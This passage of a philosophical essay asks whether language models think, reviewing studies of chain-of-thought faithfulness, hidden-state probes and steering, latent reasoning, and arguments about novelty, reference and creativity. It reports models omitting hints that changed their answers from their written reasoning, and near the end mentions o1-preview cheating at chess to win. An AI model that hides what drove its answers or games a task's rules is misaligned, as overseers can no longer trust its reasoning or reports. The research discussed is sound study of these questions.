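In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign that the hint had changed it.

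These figures measure omissions, and an incomplete record can still contain steps that affect the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a more direct test from 2025, in which researchers found that 30% to 60% of the steps in several open models' reasoning had little effect on their answers to mathematics questions. The other 40% to 70% had a larger effect.

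The same article reports that Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text without lowering a model's score on a formal task. Kambhampati compares a chain of thought to the mumbling people do to jog their memory, in which the exact words hardly matter. His explanation is a hypothesis. Several researchers also told Quanta Magazine that results from small open models may not hold for the largest ones. Outsiders can't easily check, because the leading companies don't publish raw chains of thought. Even for the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten using Codex.

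### Answers that improve with meaningless text

*Let's Think Dot by Dot*, a 2024 paper by Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman, provides the most striking evidence against treating the written reasoning as the thought. They trained a small transformer, with 34 million adjustable numbers, to determine whether any three entries in a list add up to zero modulo 10, as 2, 3 and 5 do. One version answered immediately, and another produced a row of dots first. The version with dots solved lists that the other could not, and its advantage grew with the length of the list, up to 12 entries.

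The dots carry no information, but each one gives the network another position at which to compute. A list of 12 entries contains 220 possible trios, and the network can check different trios at the same time in the hidden states at different dots. The useful computation in this case clearly happened in those hidden states.

The transformer learned to use the dots only after special training, with examples that laid out the computation in a form it could carry out in parallel, so we can't conclude that models normally use their words as meaningless filler. Merrill said in Quanta Magazine that there is "no guarantee" that a chain of thought is meaningful, which is weaker than saying it never is.

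### Reading a decision before the reasoning starts

A model's written reasoning may be an afterthought if its answer was fixed before the reasoning began. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which could either call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. A probe was trained to predict that choice from the hidden states just before the first token of reasoning. Given one case that ended in a tool call and one that didn't, the probe scored the tool-call case higher more than 90% of the time, for both models on both sets of test questions.

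Next they tried to change the decision. They took the average hidden state in cases that led to a tool call, subtracted the average in cases that didn't, and added or subtracted a multiple of this difference while the model ran. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions when the models wrote out their reasoning, depending on the model, the test and whether the difference was added or subtracted. Using a difference derived from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

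In one example, a user asked Qwen to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available was for setting the volume. Without a push, the model wrote that it couldn't play music. When pushed towards a tool call, it noted the same mismatch, but then reasoned that the right action must be to set the volume to 100. Using language models as judges, Esakkiraja and colleagues found that in many reversed decisions, the model had invented facts or dismissed an obvious constraint.

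People do something similar. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache mention experiments on choice blindness in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). In the best-known version, people choose the more attractive of two faces, the experimenter secretly hands them the other photograph, and many then explain why they preferred it. We still take these people to be thinking, even though their explanations are a poor guide to how they chose.

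The study is weaker evidence about timing than its title suggests. If the question makes a decision obvious, a probe can predict it before the model has made it. The probe's predictions before and after the reasoning also agreed only a little over 80% of the time, so the model may have changed some decisions while reasoning. The researchers kept intervening while the model wrote, so the reversals don't show that its state before the first word determined the decision.

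The written reasoning seems to have mattered. On one of the two tests, the strongest push reversed 49% or 62% of Qwen's decisions, depending on its direction, when the model wrote out its reasoning, and 18% or 29% when it wrote none. The push lasted longer when the model wrote out its reasoning, which may account for part of the gap, but so large a gap would be unlikely if the text did nothing.

### Why long problems need the written steps

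Defenders of the chain of thought have a good reply, which is that writing lets a transformer carry out a longer series of steps. A token passes through a fixed number of layers, so the network can take only a limited number of steps in sequence before it must produce something. Writing a result down sends it back to the first layer, where a new series of steps can begin. A dot can't carry a result back, because it is the same dot whatever the network has just worked out. Dots help with 220 trios that the network can check side by side, but they are little use when each step needs the result of the last.

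In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and followed the intermediate results through its layers. The number 21 became prominent first, then 42, then the answer, 49. The gap between 21 and 42 was about 8% of the network's depth. If every step took that long, the network would run out of layers after about a dozen steps, and a long proof has far more than that.

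They also suppressed the hidden states that carry such intermediate results in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its accuracy on school arithmetic problems held up much better when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. This suggests that the written working stored intermediate results that the hidden states would otherwise have had to carry.

The written reasoning can help produce the answer, but it is not a faithful transcript of the hidden computation. The hidden states may do all the reasoning for a short problem, but for a long one, the best candidate for the thinking is the network together with its text.

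### Models that reason without words

Some researchers have tried to do without the text by feeding hidden states back into the network. Coconut uses the last hidden state at one position, in place of a word, as the input to the next. Soft Thinking feeds in a weighted blend of words. If the model gives "add" a 60% chance and "subtract" 40%, the next input is 0.6 times the numbers that stand for "add" plus 0.4 times those that stand for "subtract". Supporters hope such "latent thoughts" can replace written steps, take up less room, and keep several lines of reasoning open at once.

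Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, turned these hopes into four criteria. The central one, causality, compares the model's predictions after the written reasoning with its predictions after the hidden state that replaces it. With *D*(*T*) as the average difference between the two sets of predictions, and *D*(∅) as the difference when the model gets no reasoning at all, the share of the reasoning that the hidden state recovers is

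*R* = 1 − *D*(*T*)/*D*(∅).

If leaving out the reasoning causes a difference of 2.0 and the hidden state reduces it to 0.5, then *R* is 0.75.

The researchers audited six methods. They ran three, which need no extra training, on five open models across 23 sets of reasoning problems. The other three, CODI, SIM-CoT and CoLaR, train small models to reason in hidden states, and the researchers tested these on school arithmetic.

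| Criterion | What it requires | Methods without training | CODI and SIM-CoT | CoLaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causality | The hidden state can replace the written reasoning without changing what follows | No | Yes | No |
| Minimality | It keeps only what the answer needs | No | No | No |
| Separability | Answers that differ in meaning have distinguishable states | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stability | Rewording an answer doesn't change its state, and the state reflects any uncertainty about the answer | No | Yes | Yes |

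The audit tested only the part of stability that concerns uncertainty. The methods without training separated answers no better than a copy of the question did, so their hidden states apparently encoded the question rather than the reasoning. Seddik and Fard also cite audits in which accuracy didn't change when the model bypassed its latent thoughts, so hidden steps, like written ones, can have no effect on accuracy.

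The criteria of stability and separability match the ordinary idea of a thought quite well. Stability fits because people can put the same thought in different words, and separability fits because different thoughts should be different states. Minimality is harder to justify, because someone who works out that 13 is prime while humming a tune has still had the thought.

A deeper problem with Causality is that its standard is the written reasoning. If a model's text gives a false account of how it reached its answer, a hidden state that perfectly replaced the text would preserve that false account. Engineers can use the criteria to judge when a hidden state can stand in for a piece of writing, but the criteria don't establish whether either of them is a thought.

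### Hidden states that a model can put into words

In their July 2026 paper, Gurnee and colleagues started from global workspace theory, a theory of the human brain. According to this theory, most of the brain's work goes on in specialised systems, outside awareness. A few items at a time enter a shared workspace, where many systems can use them. People can talk about those items, hold them in mind and reason with them.

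To look for something similar in Claude, the researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens. It works roughly as follows:

1. Measure how a tiny change in the hidden states at one layer would change the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones.
2. Average this effect over a thousand texts, so that what remains is a general tendency and not a quirk of one context.
3. Multiply the hidden states at that layer by the averaged effect, and convert the result into a score for every word, as the model does when it chooses its output.

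The top of the list contains words the model is disposed to say if the occasion arises, even if it never arises. The researchers use the name "J-space" for the part of the hidden states that a few such words can explain. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the hidden states.

When Claude was asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in its middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the hidden states and changed nothing else, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden middle step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

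Beyond the earlier swap of Texas for California, the researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest. They used another method to find each middle step, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside. Swapping the part inside changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the part outside changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when they stopped the change from spreading back into the J-space.

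Another experiment separated deliberate tasks from automatic ones. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote good Spanish when asked to continue the passage. So Claude had information about the language in two forms and used only one of them to answer questions.

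These are the best candidates yet for unwritten thoughts, but the lens gives only a list of words. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" would fit both "spiders have eight legs" and "eight spiders have legs". Only a sentence, or a state with a similar structure, can be true or false. The network must track how the items relate, or it could not answer correctly so often, but the researchers acknowledge that their tool can't show how it does this.

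The tool also misses ideas that take more than one token to name. In a test of whether swapping one word would carry over to several kinds of question, such as those about a country's capital and its language, only 76 of 192 swaps worked at normal strength. The researchers were studying their own company's models, though Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open model, according to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

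### What the workspace shows about consciousness

Philosophers doubted that language models are conscious partly because transformers lack a global workspace, but that reason is now weaker. The other missing feature, feedback loops, is still absent within a single pass through the network, although a model does read back what it writes.

Gurnee and colleagues claim only that Claude has something like access consciousness, which means that information is available for reasoning and report. They take no position on whether any experience accompanies it. One of their experiments shows why the two are easy to confuse. Claude normally describes its own "stream of consciousness" in the language of feeling. When the researchers suppressed part of the J-space, these descriptions became flat and mechanical, but so did Claude's description of a person opening a letter from a long-lost friend. The J-space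 evidently helps Claude write about experience, whether its own or someone else's, so the result isn't evidence either way about whether Claude has any.

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, hold that being conscious of something is the same as having it in the workspace. They therefore take the result seriously as a step towards machine consciousness. But they point out that Claude has no body, no lasting memory of its conversations and no activity of its own between inputs. They also admit that critics could argue the theory is wrong because Claude has a workspace and obviously feels nothing. The experiments can't decide between these readings, because both sides agree about what is in the hidden states. Hugging Face's *J-Space* likewise concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has experiences.

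### Whether an output can be a thought

A page of reasoning is not itself a thought. If someone prints out "47 × 20 = 940, 47 × 3 = 141" and switches off the model that wrote it, the equations are still true and a reader can think the thoughts they express, but the page cannot add 940 and 141.

While the model is running, the same text helps produce the next step, so if the model thinks at all, the text is part of its thinking, as jottings are part of how a person works out a long sum. Clark and Chalmers might also count the written 940 as something the model believes, like the address in Otto's notebook. But the model would already need beliefs of its own, and only its hidden states could supply them.

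An output can therefore express a thought or take part in thinking, but it can't be a thought on its own. It also may not express the thought that produced it. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed a hint but left it out of its written argument, any thought about the hint was in its hidden states.

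## Whether finding something new is a sign of thought

Researchers can't yet tell by inspecting a model's hidden states whether any of them are thoughts, so people often argue from results. For example, they say that a program must have been thinking because it disproved a famous conjecture. They may mean that only a thinking thing can find something new, or only that finding something new is evidence of thinking.

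### New things that nobody thought of

A process can produce something new without thinking. In 1975, Japanese researchers found bacteria feeding on by-products of nylon manufacture. Nylon dates from the 1930s, so the ability to digest these by-products was probably new, and it was useful to the bacteria. Natural selection produced it by keeping the random mutations that helped. Nothing in the process had first represented nylon or a way of digesting it.

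Exhaustive search can also find new things. In 1769, the mathematician Leonhard Euler proposed a conjecture which implied that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fifth power. In 1966, L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin refuted it with a computer search, which found that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

There are only about 18 million ways to choose four numbers below 144, so a program that tries them all is certain to find this combination. Such a program can be written in a few lines of code, without any insight into fifth powers.

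Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension". In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (2009), he quotes a critic who complained in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, something could build a flawless machine without knowing how. Dennett thinks the critic described the theory correctly and was wrong only to find it absurd. In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, he credits Turing with a similar discovery. Computers used to be people, who had to understand arithmetic to do their jobs, and Turing saw that a machine could do the same work without understanding any arithmetic.

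A competent machine may still understand some things. In remarks published by Big Think, Dennett says comprehension is an effect of many competences, not a separate source of them. If he is right, a critic can't dismiss a language model just by saying it has "only" competence, because human understanding is also built from competences.

### Thinking that finds nothing new

Thought doesn't require novelty either. A shopper who works out that three £4 sandwiches will leave her £8 from a £20 note is thinking, although she has done hundreds of similar sums. Much scientific work is also routine, but the people doing it are surely thinking. In an essay for O'Reilly, the technology writer Mike Loukides points out that a dozen or so physicists did the revolutionary work in quantum mechanics, but thousands of others had to test the theory and fit the missing pieces together.

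So a critic who proved that language models only recombine their training data would not have proved that they don't think.

### When a new result is evidence

Novelty could still be evidence of thought. A result counts as evidence if a system is more likely to produce it by thinking than in some other way. The fifth powers are not evidence of thought, because a program that tries every combination will find them whether or not it thinks.

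Blind search can't reach most new results. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 words, so a program that finds a new 100-word proof after a few hundred attempts must have some way of ignoring nearly all of them. Similarly, if every step of a problem offers ten options, three steps give 1,000 paths and twenty give 10²⁰. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block quotes the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who thought the task of intelligence was to avert this "exponential explosion of search".

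On this view, finding something new in few attempts is better evidence of intelligence than novelty alone. That seems right, but such evidence isn't conclusive, because natural selection also finds new things without trying every possibility. It does this by building on partial successes.

### Block's machine

Another way to produce good answers without thinking is to look them up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, some scholars trace Turing's test back to Descartes, who doubted that any machine could arrange words in new ways to answer whatever people said to it. Block's machine seems to do exactly that:

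1. Its programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly.
2. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, types the fourth sentence of one of them, and continues in the same way.

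The programmers might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine could then chat like Aunt Bertha for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the programmer who thought of the pun is the clever one. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. His machine may surprise the interrogator, but it can only give replies that its programmers stored. He allows that if a machine could learn and solve problems by general principles, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is her own and not her parents'.

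### Why no trained network is such a table

A table of every text a language model could receive would be impossibly large, but most of those texts are gibberish, so Block considers only conversations that make sense. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. If only 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe (Choi, 2026, *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*).

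A trained network with a trillion adjustable numbers, at 16 bits each, holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Even if each stored reply took only one bit, the network would have room for less than 2% of the replies to those 10¹⁵ opening sentences, and none for replies later in the conversation. A network that can respond sensibly to nearly any opening must therefore work out most of its replies.

Block knew of this objection and answered that his machine only has to be logically possible. That is a good answer for his purpose of refuting a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies. But the machine would be too big to fit in the universe, so people who want to explain what an actual language model does can ignore it.

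Ruling out the lookup table leaves other explanations that don't involve thought. Block himself suggests a hybrid that combines a modest stock of conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. If a user had mentioned that her boyfriend made her come to the session, ELIZA could later ask whether her latest remark had anything to do with that. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a modern version, in which language models memorise many answers and use shallow rules to adapt them to new questions.

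Unfamiliar questions can help distinguish these possibilities. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so can't supply 13 × 12. A correct answer to a question that is new to the system shows that the system didn't just retrieve the answer, though it is hard to be sure that a question is new to a large language model.

Even a fully general procedure may involve no thought. Choi proposes that a system "knows" a subject if a description of fixed length lets it answer an unlimited number of questions correctly. A short program for long multiplication meets this standard, but few people would say the program thinks.

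Block's second example is harder to judge. He imagines a computer that works out what you would type by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. It could produce a philosophical argument that nobody had stored in it, but Block thinks it would only be mimicking you doing philosophy. Supporters of the systems reply to Searle's Chinese Room could disagree, because the calculation reproduces everything that happens in your brain when you think.

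### Names for new things

Some people who deny that language models have minds compare them to libraries, which pass on what people have written. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call this view "bibliotechnism" and test it by asking how a model's words refer to things.

A photocopier has no knowledge of Shakespeare, but its copy of a page about him still refers to him because the words trace back to a person who wrote about him. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative reference. They think new sentences can get meaning in a similar way. A crude program that swaps names might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is false, and perhaps nobody had written it before, but it has meaning because its words and grammar come from people. So new sentences alone don't refute the library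 view.

New names are a bigger problem. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and give true facts under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although presumably nobody had ever used it for him. In a second, stronger case, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them. The argument from these cases is roughly:

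1. If a language model has no beliefs, desires or intentions, its words can refer to things only by inheriting their reference from people.
2. The new names do refer to things.
3. They can't have inherited this from the training data, where nobody used those names for those things.
4. The model's use of a new name is well explained by supposing that it intends the name to stand for Robespierre, or for part of the picture.
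5. A system has beliefs, desires and intentions if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well.
6. So new names are evidence that language models have these states.

The fifth premise is interpretationism, a family of views that includes Dennett's. Lederman and Mahowald don't claim to have proved it, but they say that anyone who thinks it might be true should become more confident that language models have intentions. They also assume, without testing, that models can do the picture task reliably.

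Their opponents can reply that a new name inherits its reference from people in some other way than through the training data. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- People who rate a model's answers during training may connect its words to the world. But models without this training could probably invent names too.
- The designers may have intended its words to refer, just as a thermometer's makers intended its readings to stand for temperatures, including ones that nobody has ever thought about. But if two teams built the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure the probability of sentences, it would be odd if only the chatbot's words meant anything.
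- The user may intend the name to stand for whoever fits the description. But a random process could, by a fluke, produce the same prompt, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- Readers may give the name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising reply, but a reader can also find meaning in letters that the wind has blown in the sand.

The answer about the user is the least convincing, because it is unclear whether a name invented in response to an accidental prompt refers to anyone. A simpler problem with the Robespierre case is that a find-and-replace command could change "Robespierre" to "Marion Starlight" in an encyclopaedia article. The new name would seem to refer to him just as well, but nobody would credit the command with intentions. The picture case avoids this problem because there is no old name to replace. The evidence would be better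 still if the model could also answer unexpected questions about the parts it had named.

Philosophers also attack the first two premises. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, would reject the second. They imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window and says it is a bat. She means the animal, but the object is a piece of sports equipment. What she said seems false, so her intention must help determine what her word means. They argue that language models have no such intentions, in which case "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody.

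Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, would reject the first premise. They hold that meaning is "a low bar" and depends on social conventions, so a chatbot's sentence about Madrid can be true even if the chatbot has no mind. This is persuasive for "Madrid", which has an established use, but it is less clear how it applies to a name that a model has just invented, because no convention exists for it yet.

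### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, proposed treating originality as a sign of a mind. They complained that Turing's test encourages programmers to trick the judges. To pass their Lovelace Test, a program must produce an output that its designers can't explain. Marks, in *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test*, distinguishes results that programmers didn't expect from results that they still can't explain in hindsight, so the surprise of AlphaGo's move 37 would not be enough by itself.

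But an output that nobody can explain need not be original. Suppose that a language model produces a fine poem, and its designers can't work out how. Years later, a librarian finds the same poem, word for word, in an obscure book that was in the training data. The model had copied the poem, and had seemed to pass the test only because its designers didn't know what was in their data.

An original output may also be easy to explain. Lander and Parkin knew exactly how their program found the fifth powers, but the result was new to mathematics. If neuroscientists could explain every step that led Kekulé to the benzene ring, his idea would still be just as original. The test measures what the designers know, which is a poor guide to whether the output is new and an even worse guide to whether the program thinks.

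Mark Riedl's later version, *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, drops the requirement about explanation. A judge asks for a type of work that meets certain conditions, such as a love story with an alien abduction, a heroine who saves the world and a talking cat that helps her. The judge keeps adding conditions until the program fails, and its score is the number of challenges it passes, averaged across judges. This is a sensible way to measure how well a program handles requests it wasn't prepared for. But the work only has to be as good as an average, unskilled person could manage, so a program can pass with an unoriginal story.

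### Creators who judge and care

Another view is that creativity requires an agent who chooses what to work on and values the result. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* quotes an early version of this view from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote in 1887 that a reasoning machine has no originality or initiative and "cannot find its own problems". Loukides similarly says AlphaGo can play Go but "can't want to play Go". He thinks revolutionary thinking requires a desire to go beyond what people already know.

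This view combines several requirements. Choosing one's own problems can't be necessary for thought, because a student who solves a problem that her supervisor chose is still thinking. Programs already judge results in one sense, since AlphaGo estimates which positions are good. But giving a position a high score isn't the same as caring about it, and natural selection also keeps what works without valuing anything.

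Caring about the result is different, because wanting a proof to be correct is a propositional attitude. If creativity requires caring, then anything creative has at least one thought. But creativity would then be useless as evidence of thought, because we would have to know whether a program cared about its work, and therefore whether it had thoughts, before we could tell whether it had been creative.

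Loukides also suggests looking for signs of wanting in what models do. He mentions a study in which OpenAI's o1-preview cheated at chess to win, while the older GPT-4o did not, and wonders whether this was a mistake in reasoning or a sign of something like a will. Such behavior is a better place to look for desires than the novelty of a result, because a system that wants something should try another way to get it when the usual way fails. But the researchers had given the model the goal of winning, so its cheating shows at most that it pursued their goal flexibly.
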